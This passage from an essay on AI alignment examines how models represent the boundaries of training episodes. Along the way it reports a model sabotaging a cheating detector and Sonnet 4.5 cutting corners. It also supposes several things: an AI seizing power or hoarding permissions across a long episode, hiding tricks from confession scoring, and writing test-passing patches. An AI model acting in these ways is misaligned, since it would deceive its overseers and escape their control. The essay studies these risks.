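An agent can also know how much of an episode is left and make little use of it. *AgentTime* (2026), a test of whether agents can work for a requested length of time, reports that they still fail when given timestamps. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) investigated whether training with rewards helps. They trained agents to complete tasks in simulated apps and told them the total and remaining budget at every turn. The budget varied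 randomly between episodes, so counting elapsed steps was not enough.

When the agents were rewarded only for completing the task, they used about the same amount whatever their budget, and made around one app call per turn. Agents trained to expect no reward if they went over budget made about 1.9 calls per turn when they had 10 turns, and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Every agent had the same countdown, so the difference came from the reward. The better budget-based rewards also worked for budgets not used in training.

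Oddly, letting attempts run past the limit helped. When the training software stopped them at the limit, as at the end of an ordinary episode, success within budget was on average 7.6 percentage points below the best method. The gap was 3.3 points when the software let them continue and then scored them zero. Attempts that overrun contain the excess actions, so training can discourage those actions.

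An agent can know how much is left and still misjudge how much it will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed partly finished tasks to five leading models and asked at each turn how much more budget the task would take. On every task, all five models guessed too low more often than too high. In attempts that eventually failed, they usually still judged success possible after 60% of the budget had been used. In the coin collector example, this corresponds to predicting future coins badly, which a perfect clock wouldn't fix.

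Anthropic has trained some Claude models to use a running count of the tokens they have left. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives its total allowance of tokens at the start of a conversation and an update after each tool call. The allowance covers the text the model can take in at once, so it does not necessarily run out when a training episode ends. Still, the model's behaviour changed with its estimate of how much was left. Anthropic found that it wrapped up work early as it neared what it took to be its limit, and Fortune (2025) reported that the AI lab Cognition had seen it cut corners even with plenty of room left. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this habit.

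Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, can receive a countdown for a single piece of work. Anthropic's *Task budgets* explains that the countdown covers everything the model does in response to one user message, and that the next ordinary message starts a fresh budget. The countdown shows only how many tokens are left. Like the coin collector, a model can follow it without representing other episodes. Good timing earns the same reward whether or not the model represents them, so that reward doesn't encourage the model to learn that other episodes exist.

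## Can a goal stop at the end of the episode without the model representing the episode?

Suppose a chatbot cares only whether its reply to a question is honest. Honesty is a property of the reply, so nothing that happens afterward can make it more or less honest. Carlsmith uses this case to show that a goal can be limited to the episode without referring to episodes or calendar time. It is enough that, in practice, the model doesn't care about consequences after the episode ends.

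By that standard, the objection's first premise looks too strong. But a goal can stop at the end of the episode for several reasons, some more durable than others:

1. The content of the goal includes the limit, as in "coins in this episode".
2. The goal is about an object that happens to lie inside the episode, such as one reply.
3. The model is ignorant of anything after the episode, so a goal with no limit has nothing further to apply to.
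4. The algorithm that chooses the actions plans only to the end of the episode.

If the limit is part of the goal's content, it is indexical (it refers to "this episode"), so the model seems to need some state that picks out the current episode. Other kinds of limit may not require such a state.

### Goals about things that end

A coin-collecting model might aim only to get as many coins as possible into the jar on its table. If the reset removes the jar after ten minutes, the goal ends then too. The model has to represent the jar, which it can see, but not the episode.

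Whether a goal is bounded depends on exactly what the goal is. A model whose goal is for this reply to be honest has a bounded goal, but one whose goal is for the world to contain as many honest replies as possible does not, and it might lie today if that led to ten honest replies tomorrow. The two models would be hard to tell apart in ordinary conversation.

Many natural objects of a goal also outlast the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model that has five minutes to work on a mathematics problem and learns the goal of getting that problem solved. The problem still exists after the five minutes are up. If the model thought it was unlikely to solve the problem itself, it could spend the time writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century.

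If a model wants to be the one that solves the problem, whether its goal stops at the end of the episode depends on what it counts as itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, an essay on models that seek reward, points out that the text that models learn from usually refers to an AI by a single name, as though all its running copies were one thing. A model that picked up this habit could count a success in a later episode as its own.

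### Rain in Z-land

Perry's shopper seemed to show that some actions depend on an indexical belief. In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry described a simpler kind of thought, which depends on a place without representing it. He imagines Z-land, a small region whose people never travel, never hear from anyone elsewhere, and have no name for where they live. When a Z-lander sees rain and says "It's raining", the others reach for their umbrellas. Whether the remark is true depends only on the weather in Z-land, but nothing in the sentence or the thought stands for Z-land.

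Z-landers don't need to represent Z-land because the rain they see and the rain that would wet them always fall in the same place. Perry calls the place an *unarticulated constituent* of what they say. In his terms, their beliefs concern Z-land without being about it.

A coin collector that has never encountered anything beyond its ten-minute episode is in a similar position. Its goal is "get coins" with no time limit, which is the all-time sum Σ *c(t)*. But the only minutes it represents are those ten, so each plan gets the same score under the all-time goal as under the bounded one.

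This works only while the Z-landers are isolated. If they had a telephone, "It's raining" might describe the weather in another valley, and they would have to start asking where it was raining.

Philosophers disagree about what Z-landers' sentences mean. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents* argues that "It's raining" says only that it is raining at a certain time and is neutral about place. Listeners look for a place because they care about rain locally, where it makes people wet and carrots grow. If the same is true of the collector, its goal would simply be coins, and the episode would matter only because its coins are the ones the collector knows about. On Perry's account, the goal would already concern this episode. Beñat Esnaola argues that some philosophers have misread Perry, and that an unarticulated constituent is part of what makes a thought true or false. If so, the content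 of the collector's goal would be limited to the episode, although nothing in the model represents that limit.

The disagreement matters less for AI safety than it might seem to, because both accounts describe the goal of a model that has encountered only one episode. The model's goal after it discovers that there are more episodes depends on how the network generalizes, which neither account predicts.

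### The boxed agent

When the algorithm limits an agent's goal to the current episode, the agent doesn't have to be ignorant of later ones. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that could know everything about later episodes and still give them no weight. BoMAI is a mathematical construction that nobody could run, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

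Each of BoMAI's episodes has *m* steps, numbered from 0 to *m* − 1. Let *r*(*i*, *j*) be the reward at step *j* of episode *i*. When BoMAI is at step *j*, the value of a policy is the average it expects for

*r*(*i*, *j*) + *r*(*i*, *j* + 1) + … + *r*(*i*, *m* − 1).

BoMAI follows the policy with the highest value. The sum contains no rewards from episode *i* + 1, so they can't affect the choice.

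BoMAI's predictions can extend beyond the current episode. They come from a separate world-model, which takes in the history of every episode so far. At the start of each episode, BoMAI adopts the world-model that is most probable given that history. It can learn in episode 3 from episodes 1 and 2, and could in principle forecast episode 4 correctly while ignoring that episode in its plans.

Whether BoMAI represents the current episode depends on whether its planner counts as part of "the model", which the objection leaves unclear. The planner contains the numbers *i* and *m* because its designers wrote them in, but the world-model may contain nothing of the kind. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, adds that the world-model need not include any recognizable representation of the state of the world.

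An agent like this has no reason to experiment now in order to do better in later episodes, so Cohen and colleagues don't leave that decision to it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions, and this happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from such an episode. The system as a whole therefore sometimes gives up reward for a later benefit, even though its planner never does.

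The "box" is a sealed room containing the computer and a human operator, who reads BoMAI's messages and types in replies and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn zero. BoMAI can influence the outside world only through the operator. The operator can't leave until the rewards for that episode have been given out, so any power BoMAI gained outside would come too late to increase those rewards.

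Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument themselves. The computer stores the rewards in memory, and someone could alter that memory afterwards. If nobody has ever done so, BoMAI's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could be the number the operator enters or the number the memory eventually holds. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting some process that changes the memory next week, because the altered number would still count as reward for *this* episode. A sum that stops at step *m* − 1 limits which rewards count, but not when the events that determine them take place.

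Their solution is to make BoMAI favour world-models that need little memory during an episode, by multiplying a world-model's initial probability by a number *β* below 1 for each extra memory cell. A world-model can save memory by treating everything outside the room as frozen until the episode ends, and an agent that believes the outside is frozen has no incentive to try to change it. Cohen and colleagues prove that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless world-models approaches 1. The proof assumes that harmful world-models need more memory than the true one, which is plausible but unproven.

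The word "eventually" excludes the early period, for which they offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. In the objection, by contrast, the model learns about the boundary only after its goal has settled.

This kind of limit is hard to apply to a neural network, which usually has no separate planner with *m* written into it. Developers can limit the *training* algorithm instead. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that trains each action on its immediate reward alone, with any foresight coming from an overseer's approval of that action. This limits only the updates, so the resulting network could still want coins tomorrow if wanting them never lowered its reward. Even limiting the updates is harder than it looks, as Krueger and colleagues found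 with their supposedly short-sighted learners.

### Telling the model and offering a trade

The mine from the earlier example can help separate these cases. Digging it costs the collector 3 coins in this episode and brings 7 extra coins in the next. A tester can tell the model that another episode follows and that the mine will still be there, then let it choose whether to dig.

Both steps are necessary. If there is no mine to dig, every collector picks up coins, regardless of what it has been told about later episodes. If there is a mine but the model has no information about anything after minute 10, digging appears to lose 3 coins for no gain, so a model with an unbounded goal declines to dig, just as a model with a bounded goal would.

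| What limits the goal | Choice before the model is told | Choice after it is told | What else would make it dig |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content: "coins in this episode" | Picks up coins | Picks up coins | Learning that the episode lasts 20 minutes |
| Object: "coins in this jar" | Picks up coins | Picks up coins | Learning that the jar survives the reset |
| Ignorance of later episodes | Picks up coins | Digs the mine | Nothing else is needed |
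| Algorithm: a planner that stops at minute 10 | Picks up coins | Picks up coins | Programmers extending the planner to minute 20 |

Only the model limited by ignorance changes its choice when it learns about the next episode. To distinguish the remaining rows, the experimenters have to run further trials in which they move the boundary, keep the jar or reprogram the planner. A real network could have a mixture of these limits rather than fit a single row.

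A similar trade can arise in conversation. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses an agent that imitates a human and gives no weight to the future. Such an agent would never give someone an unusually simple plan now to make them easier to imitate while they carry it out, but an agent that cared about its later accuracy might.

A model that refuses the mine may still want coins over all time, because if it knows it is in training, it may refuse in order to protect that goal. Carlsmith therefore suggests offering such trades before the model has situational awareness, and training it not to take them. This leaves a narrow window, because the model has to know that there will be coins later but not that developers are shaping its goals. It might help to tell the model only that a bell will ring and a new round will begin. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking has the same ambiguity, since it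 covers both models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some other aim.

The model may also not believe the offer. In an essay for Redwood Research, Mallen raises this problem for "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container. The model has little reason to trust the developers, and training against what it does in these tests may just teach it that the offers are false. Mines could have the same problem if developers promise ones during training that never produce anything. A model might then learn to ignore the promise and keep wanting later coins.

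Digging can also mislead. Suppose the model can dig in every episode to benefit the next one. If it always digs, each episode loses 3 coins and gains 7 from the mine dug before it, for a net gain of 4. A model that wants coins only in its own episode might reason that its counterparts in other episodes think exactly as it does, and dig as its part of an unspoken bargain. *IID vs Myopia* defines short-sightedness as refusing certain trades that would leave every decision point better off, and warns that this definition breaks down if the agent uses a decision theory that cooperates in such dilemmas.

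### Why ordinary training can't tell them apart

For any plan *a*, let *E(a)* be the coins the model collects in this episode and *L(a)* the coins it collects later. A model with the bounded goal ranks plans by *E(a)*, and a model with the all-time goal ranks them by *E(a)* + *L(a)*. If nothing the model does now can affect later episodes, *L(a)* is the same for every plan, and adding it doesn't change the ranking. The model then chooses the same plan and earns the same reward under either goal. This is true of all four rows in the table. Training can separate the goals by reward only if *L(a)* varies from plan to plan and the best plan for later episodes differs from the best plan for this one.

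Stronger pressure to earn reward doesn't help. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins in places where coins are the only gold things. A model that wants gold objects in general scores perfectly there, however harshly training punishes a missed coin. To distinguish the two, developers have to include something like a gold cupcake that is easier to reach than a coin. The mine does this for time. (There is one small difference even without it, because a model that thinks about later episodes during this one is wasting effort.)

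*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* argues that current training setups rarely include such trades because they mostly keep episodes isolated, so a desire for reward in later episodes could survive without the model having to hide it. This would change if developers trained many copies of a model on a shared codebase and scored each copy on its own subtask. A copy that stopped to help the others would lose reward, as the collector does when it digs. Scoring confessions separately creates a similar trade, because a model may have an incentive to hide a trick so that it can keep using it in later episodes.

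For near-future models that seek reward, the essay gives a 55% chance that their goal is limited to reward in the current episode, partly on the expectation that episodes will interact somewhat. It gives a 20% chance that their goal includes reward in later episodes but they do nothing to protect that goal from training, and a 25% chance that they have this longer-term goal and do protect it. These are tentative personal estimates.

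### What is left of the premise

A bounded goal doesn't have to represent the current episode, so the first premise is false as a general claim. The jar-filler only has to represent a jar, and BoMAI's designers put the boundary into its planner. Even when the limit is part of the goal's content, it can be as simple as "coins before the clock runs out".

Behavior timed to the end of an episode doesn't show that a model has a goal that stops there. The Hopper robot may leap at the last moment because its goal stops at the time limit, or simply because it never received any reward after that limit.

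The premise is easier to defend as a claim about which goals *stay* bounded. If a goal is limited to the current episode only because the model doesn't know about later ones, that limit disappears once the model learns that they exist and that it can affect them. Something else then has to keep the goal within the episode, and ordinary training on isolated episodes rewards a model equally whether or not it has such a limit.

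## In what units would a model measure an episode, and what counts as one after training?

If training gives a model a goal with a time limit, the model has to measure that limit in some unit, which may not be the one its developers have in mind. The incentivized episode is a stretch of calendar time, but Carlsmith doubts that a model in training would naturally think in those terms, especially before it has situational awareness. It might instead use some form of *model time*. An agent in a simulated world might count the simulation's time steps, and a chatbot might count tokens or forward passes (runs through the network that each produce one token).

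Model time and calendar time can easily differ. Developers may pause a training run and restart it later, or run a simulation at different speeds. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a user who leaves for a café mid-conversation and returns two hours later. For the agent, no time has passed unless the software sends the current time with the next message.

### Does model time make longer goals more likely?

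Carlsmith thinks the difference makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. He argues that a goal stays within the episode only if it stays within some unit of calendar time, so a model that measures in other units, or has no clear sense of time while its goals form, is less likely to end up with that limit. He also worries that his emphasis on episodes makes them look like a more natural unit for a model's motivations than they are.

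His argument is weaker for the training run itself. Suppose developers give the reward right after an agent's hundredth click. If they pause the run for a week at click 50, the reward comes a week late, and so does the last consequence that can affect an update. The pause adds a week to both the incentivized episode and the time the hundred clicks take. As long as the reward arrives when the model's count reaches a hundred, a goal limited by that count ends when the episode does.

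The count can also end before the incentivized episode does. If the reward depends on a rating that a user gives the next morning, the incentivized episode lasts until then, and a goal that stops at the last click is too short. Carlsmith gives an example with a much smaller unit, the prediction of a single token. He notes that the usual architecture gives a language model an incentive to do some of its computing for the benefit of later tokens, so it would be a mistake to call each prediction an episode and conclude that training never pushes the model to look further ahead.

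During training, reward tends to correct a limit that is too short and doesn't change one that happens to match the episode. The larger discrepancies appear after training, when the model works at a different speed.

### A hundred clicks

Carlsmith imagines a personal assistant that learns to finish each task within 100 clicks or keystrokes, because that is its budget in training. He leaves open how that budget would translate into calendar time once the model understands its situation better or starts acting in the real world.

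Suppose that in training the 100 clicks took ten minutes, and that the model came to care only about what happens before its hundredth click. One customer uses it to fill in forms on a fast computer. Another has it organize a conference, where it mostly waits between clicks for people to reply.

| | Time per click | Period the goal covers | Does an effect after 5 minutes count? | Does an effect after 4 days count? |
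| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | Yes | No |
| Filling in forms | 1.2 seconds | 2 minutes | No | No |
| Organizing a conference | About 5 hours | 3 weeks | Yes | Yes |

When the model fills in forms, its goal covers less time than it did in training. It gives no weight to errors that appear after three minutes, which may make its work worse, but it cares about nothing later than the ten minutes that training covered. In the conference job, the same goal covers about 3,000 times as long as a training episode, so it includes consequences later than any that training updates responded to. For example, a favour to a venue manager in the first week can pay off in the third, and so can access to a mailbox that the model talks somebody into giving it.

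The mismatch can therefore lengthen or shorten the limit, since 100 clicks take less time on faster computers and more time when the work involves people. Carlsmith's conclusion still has some support, because developers usually deploy one model in many settings. If some are fast and some slow, the goal reaches past the training episode in the slow ones.

A limit in clicks is also weak because the model partly controls how fast it uses them. A coin collector with one click left could wait a day for its mine to produce and then use that click to collect the coins. A ten-minute limit would have expired during the wait. Counting the time steps of a simulation avoids this problem, since waiting uses up steps too.

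Reward can't determine which unit a model learns if limits in different units always run out together. If 100 clicks, 20,000 tokens and ten minutes always ended at the same moment in training, goals limited by any of them would earn the same reward. Developers could separate them by varying the speed of the environment and scoring only what happens within a fixed number of minutes. The model would then need a clock, but Carlsmith expects many assistants to know the time anyway because they need it for tasks like scheduling appointments. However, the countdowns that developers currently give some Claude models are in tokens.

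### Where one episode ends in current agents

In the textbook setup, the environment resets, the agent's memory resets and the reward arrives all at the same moment, but in current agent systems these events happen at different times.

One reason is that long tasks don't fit into a model's context, the text it can take in at once. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used to train the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Like *AutoCompact*, the method lets the model replace its history with a summary, up to three times per attempt in the paper's experiments, and uses one final reward for the whole attempt. That reward also trains the model's summaries.

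The summaries affect the agent's performance. When Li and colleagues kept the same coding agent and changed only the model that summarized for it, the agent fixed between 49.0% and 55.5% of the software bugs in a standard benchmark. A model whose goals covered only what happened before its current context ended would have no reason to write a useful summary, so this training discourages goals that stop at the end of the context, but not goals that continue after the final reward.

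Li and colleagues also had to define how far an action is from that reward. If the software treated each segment separately, the result would appear to arrive at the end of every segment, and early actions would get too much credit. Their correction multiplies the reward's contribution to an action by

(*γλ*)^*d*,

where *γλ* is slightly less than 1 and *d* is the number of tokens the model has yet to write before the attempt ends. Only the model's own tokens count. If a test suite runs for an hour between two tool calls, the hour adds nothing to *d*. The training algorithm here measures distance in model time, so it would be unsurprising if the model did too.

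A model may not know that a summary has replaced its history. Waites had a second program monitor an agent's token count, pause the agent and replace its memory with a summary. When he asked the agent whether this had ever happened to it, the agent said no. It could see the summary, but explained it as a briefing that the system had supplied at the start of the conversation. Waites argues that noticing the change would require remembering a time without the summary, and the procedure deletes that memory. The agent answered correctly once the software added a line stating how many times it had summarized. This is one informal test, but it suggests that if a model measures its episode from the first thing in its context, every summary restarts the count.

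The length of an episode can also change during training. *KLong* (2026) describes a training method for extremely long tasks in which developers raise the time limit in stages. A model that had learned the first stage's time limit would have the wrong one by the second stage. The software also splits each attempt into overlapping pieces that fit in the context, so the same action can appear in two pieces.

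Memory files weaken the reset between conversations. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduces a tool that lets Claude create, read, edit and delete files in a directory that persists from one conversation to the next. On Anthropic's internal test of multi-step search tasks, combining this tool with automatic removal of old tool results improved performance by 39%, compared with 29% for removal alone. The directory matters for episode-bounded goals because a model can use it to spend effort now on a note that helps only a later session. Whether that session belongs to the same episode depends on whether a single reward ever covered both, which the model can't tell from the file.

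An episode's boundary can also fall between copies of a model. Alex Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research, argues that a model has an incentive to identify with its other instances when it sends out copies of itself as sub-agents or has to stay coherent across several summaries. He suspects that such situations are much more common in current training than ones that set copies against each other. Separate rewards create the opposite incentive, as when developers score a model's review of its own work apart from the work itself. That boundary depends on the scoring, and nothing the model sees shows where it is.

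A little evidence suggests that models can draw an episode's boundary too widely. Meinke cites a model that had learned to cheat for reward and then tried to sabotage research against such cheating. According to *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, the model wrote a faulty prompt for a cheating detector that would never judge its current episode. The essay treats this as weak evidence because researchers had built the model specifically to exhibit cheating.

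### How long does a model think its episode is?

Carlsmith's definition concerns what happened in training. In his January 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen instead asks how long the model thinks its episode is when it has dangerous options. He has in mind a *reward-on-the-episode seeker*, a model whose final aim is high reward in the current episode.

His answer depends on how many actions fit into the episode. Taking power from humans would require many steps, and for this kind of model those steps would have to pay off before the reward arrives. If the model's job is to build one training environment and it expects its reward as soon as it finishes, it is unlikely to take power in time. If it regards its whole deployment as one long episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to get a high reward. Mallen adds that models might also cooperate across episodes, which would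 make a short episode less reassuring.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, May 2026), companies may want to keep training their models on real work during deployment, because that is where they see sloppy results. If they score each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole deployment, a model might treat the entire deployment as its current task, and its many copies would then have a common aim. Mallen is quite uncertain about the details, partly because nobody has a training set of whole deployments from which to learn these estimates. The estimates would probably come from medium-sized tasks and have to generalize.

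Rewarding predicted success doesn't extend the incentivized episode, as with the Hopper robot's value estimates. The episode could formally last a day even while the reward trained the model to plan months ahead.

Mallen suggests giving such models smaller jobs. A company could ask many copies each to improve one part of the training process with a small share of the budget, instead of asking one model to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He compares the drawback to that of bureaucracy, since copies that care only about their own assignments will collaborate less well. The suggestion also assumes that a model treats the boundaries of its assignment as the boundaries of its episode, and the agent systems above give it reasons both for and against doing so.

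### What "reward on the current episode" refers to in deployment

If developers don't train a model on its deployed work, there is no reward and, strictly speaking, no incentivized episode. A goal of "coins in this episode" can still apply, since there may still be coins and a clock, but a goal of "reward on the current episode" no longer has any reward to refer to. Mallen says it is ambiguous what a model with that goal would do, though he makes some predictions.

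One possibility is that developers will fix the problem because they need the model to behave sensibly, and their fix may include training it in deployment. Another is that the model will act as if it were still in training. Mallen distinguishes models that *condition* on being in training from models that don't. A conditioning model picks the action that would be best if it were in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't. A non-conditioning model gives reward less weight as it becomes more confident that it is in deployment, so whatever else it cares about has more influence on its actions.

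A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. A model can fix a bug carefully or write a quick patch that will pass the tests. If anyone is scoring, the patch earns a reward of 10 and the careful fix earns 4. The model also cares somewhat about the user, and on that account the patch is worth 1 and the careful fix 4. If *p* is the probability it assigns to being in training, a non-conditioning model compares

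patch: 10*p* + 1  careful fix: 4*p* + 4

and chooses the patch only if *p* is above ½. A conditioning model sets *p* to 1 and always chooses the patch, by 11 to 8.

Training may favour conditioning, because a model that doesn't condition will sometimes slack off when it wrongly believes it is in deployment. Mallen thinks this pressure could be weak. If a model in training is never as confident of being deployed as it will be in real use, training can't penalise what it does at that level of confidence.

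Conditioning gives the model an imaginary episode to refer to. Mallen expects the model to picture the most likely way it could be in training, based on the training it has had. If its past episodes all lasted an hour, it will presumably picture an hour-long episode. But if it is in the third week of organizing a conference, no past episode fits, and the most likely explanation that still involves training may be a new kind of training with much longer episodes.

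The May essay considers a model that gets striking evidence that no reward exists, for example because it knows that its developers don't train on deployed work. The model might condition on reward existing anyway, or fall back on other drives. It might also reflect on what it really wants, and Mallen thinks the outcome would be very hard to predict. If even one copy arrived at an ambitious long-term goal, it could pass the goal on through memory files or shared code. Meinke mentions a more benign possibility, that the model considers what a good grader would reward if there were one.

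Experiments so far show that models respond to beliefs about grading, which is only part of the question. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. They then measured how much more often each copy used the style its grader was described as rewarding. Across saved copies from one OpenAI training run, this gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Separately, a late copy was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4. That model seems ready to find a current episode on slight evidence. But the experiments told the models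 what a grader rewarded, and the paper leaves open how such a model would generalize to situations with no grading.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that models in everyday use don't look like unconditional reward-seekers, which would waste enormous effort on strategies that worked in training but plainly can't work for a real user. The author thinks the behaviour is closer to reflex. For example, a model may agree that a user dislikes a certain habit and then carry on with it, which makes little sense if the habit is a means to anyone's approval. Critics reply that models often cheat in ordinary coding work, citing results from Højmark and colleagues. The author accepts those results but thinks the behaviour depends on context. To the extent that the author is right, the puzzle about reference mostly goes away in deployment, because a reflex doesn't need to refer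 to a current episode. A reflex also has no built-in end, so nothing about it would make the model stop at an episode boundary.

### A boundary in the wrong place

The safety case for episode-bounded goals is that they give a model no reason to behave well now for the sake of power later. This holds only if "later" falls outside what the model counts as its episode. A model that takes its episode to be three weeks long can behave well for two weeks, collect permissions, and use them in the third, even though its goal is still bounded.

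Tests can miss this. Developers might offer the coin collector a mine in thousands of ten-minute episodes and find that it never digs. If its real limit is 100 clicks, that result is little evidence of what it would do in a job where 100 clicks take three weeks. To find out what the limit depends on, developers would have to repeat the trial at different speeds, across summaries, and with memory files available.

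A boundary that comes too early causes a different kind of harm. The model ignores the error that appears after three minutes, or leaves a poor summary for the next context. Developers would probably notice, and the obvious correction is to train on longer episodes, which moves the boundary later.

This complicates the reply to the objection's first premise. A model can keep its goal within a training episode by following a countdown, without situational awareness. But how much calendar time the countdown covers after training depends on facts about the model's situation that the countdown doesn't include. Learning those facts later might not help. If a model discovered that its training episodes had lasted ten minutes, it could adopt ten minutes as its limit or keep its limit of 100 clicks, and both would fit its past rewards equally well.

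Training in deployment would settle what "reward on the current episode" refers to, and Mallen expects it to make models less likely to start reflecting on what they want. But he also fears it could turn a whole deployment into one episode.

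## How much do language models know about their place in an episode, and how early?

When developers train a chatbot one reply at a time, each episode ends with a special token that the model writes to close its reply. The time left is the number of tokens the model still has to write. The model isn't given that number, but its internal activity might contain it. Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a simple formula fitted to predict the information from a network's internal activity.

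### Tokens left in a reply

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. A linear probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. It can do little computation of its own, so if it predicts something accurately, the model's internal state already contained that information in an accessible form.

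The models answered questions from up to seven datasets, which ranged from trivia to competition mathematics and included an exercise in counting down from a given number to 0. A *length probe* took the model's state at the end of the question, before it had written anything, and predicted the length of the whole reply. A *remaining-count probe* predicted the number of tokens left at every point in the reply. Merzouk and colleagues compared the remaining-count probe with a constant guess (the median for the dataset) and with a plain countdown, which starts from the length probe's prediction and subtracts one for each token. These are the average errors, in tokens, for the model Llama-3.1-8B:

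| Task | Constant guess | Plain countdown | Remaining-count probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting down to 0 | 118 | 5 | 4 |
| School mathematics | 70 | 44 | 37 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 172 | 123 | 124 |
| Trivia | 61 | 61 | 50 |

The remaining-count probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. In 13 of them it also beat the countdown by more than a token, so in those cases the model's state partway through a reply held information about length that the length probe hadn't extracted at the start. In five others it was worse than the countdown by more than a token.

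An error of 37 tokens is large when replies to the school mathematics problems averaged about 227 tokens, but much of a reply's length is due to chance. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer the same problem ten times, the length of one reply typically differed from the median of the other nine by about 35 tokens. The length probe was off by 42, which is not much worse. Some of the probe's success came from obvious features of the question, since a formula using only the prompt's length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess.

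A forecast of the remaining length should rise when something goes wrong, unlike a countdown, which can only fall. Models that reason step by step sometimes write "Wait" and go back to correct a mistake. Llama hardly ever made mistakes on the school problems, so the researchers used a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which wrote "Wait" 55 times in 1,287 replies. The probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at those points, but fell by 0.7 at comparable points in other replies.

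The model may have noticed that there was more work to do, or the probe may have learned only that replies containing the word "Wait" tend to be long. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the comparison points had similar positions in their replies but contained other words. The estimates could also be far off. In one reply that the paper shows, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 tokens when about 800 remained.

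Progress can also mean the fraction of a task that a model has completed. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) collected long worked solutions to mathematics problems from three small models and divided each solution into ten equal parts. They trained probes to identify which part a token came from. The best probe for each model was right 30% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On solutions of more than 16,000 tokens, which the probes had not been trained on, the best accuracy was 14% to 25%.

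Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that the signal may partly reflect how many tokens the model has written. If most solutions ran to 5,000 tokens, a probe that could recognize token 4,500 would predict that the solution was 90% finished, even with no information about progress on the mathematics. The drop in accuracy on very long solutions fits this explanation. They also found that a half-written solution has no single true value for progress, because the same model continuing from the same point sometimes finishes quickly and sometimes doesn't.

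### What the model contains and what it uses

A probe can find information in a network that doesn't affect what the network does. The coin collector's internal state might contain the exact number of minutes left, even if its choice between digging a mine and picking up coins depended only on how many coins were in view. A time limit on its goal would have to affect that choice.

Merzouk and colleagues tested whether changing Llama's internal activity while it answered the school mathematics problems would affect its replies. A linear probe's coefficients define a direction in the space of possible internal states, and moving the state along that direction raises the probe's estimate. Pushing the state one way along this direction at a late layer shortened replies to an average of 155 tokens, and pushing it the other way lengthened them to 283.

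So the direction can control length, but the model may not use it without intervention. Merzouk and colleagues say that settling this would require removing or replacing the natural activity along the direction to see whether the model misjudges its length. They also didn't try steering along random directions, some of which might have changed the length too. At the two earlier layers they tried, the method mostly failed, and some settings produced replies that ran on until the software cut them off.

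A model's prediction of when its reply will end also differs from knowledge of a deadline, because the model ends the reply itself, whereas the coin collector's ten minutes run out whatever it does. Merzouk and colleagues stopped generation at 1,024 tokens and excluded every reply that reached this limit, including about a third of Llama's replies on the dataset with the longest reasoning. Their results therefore cover only replies that the model ended itself.

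The results also don't show when in training the information appears. Developers had already trained all three models to follow instructions, and the paper leaves *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, for future work. Base models may well have some of the information, because predicting text includes predicting where a document ends.

### Room left in the context window

The context window is closer to a deadline, since the model can't decide how much text it will hold. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) mentions the model's management of its own context window among the new behaviours Cognition observed. According to Fortune, Cognition called Sonnet 4.5 the first model to be aware of that window. The model cut corners when it still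 had plenty of room, as described earlier. It also began to summarize its work as it neared the limit, and it gave precise but wrong estimates of how many tokens remained.

At least part of this awareness comes from the running tally that Anthropic's software supplies. Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 also receive one, but several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.1, do not receive one automatically.

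It is odd that a model with an accurate tally in view would think it was running out of room. Anthropic also found that replacing Sonnet 4.5's history with a much shorter summary didn't fully solve the problem, so engineers had to start a new agent with an empty context and written notes about the job. If the model were simply measuring the text in front of it, it should have stopped rushing once the summary freed up space. Perhaps the summary still read like the record of a job near its end, but nobody seems to have tested this.

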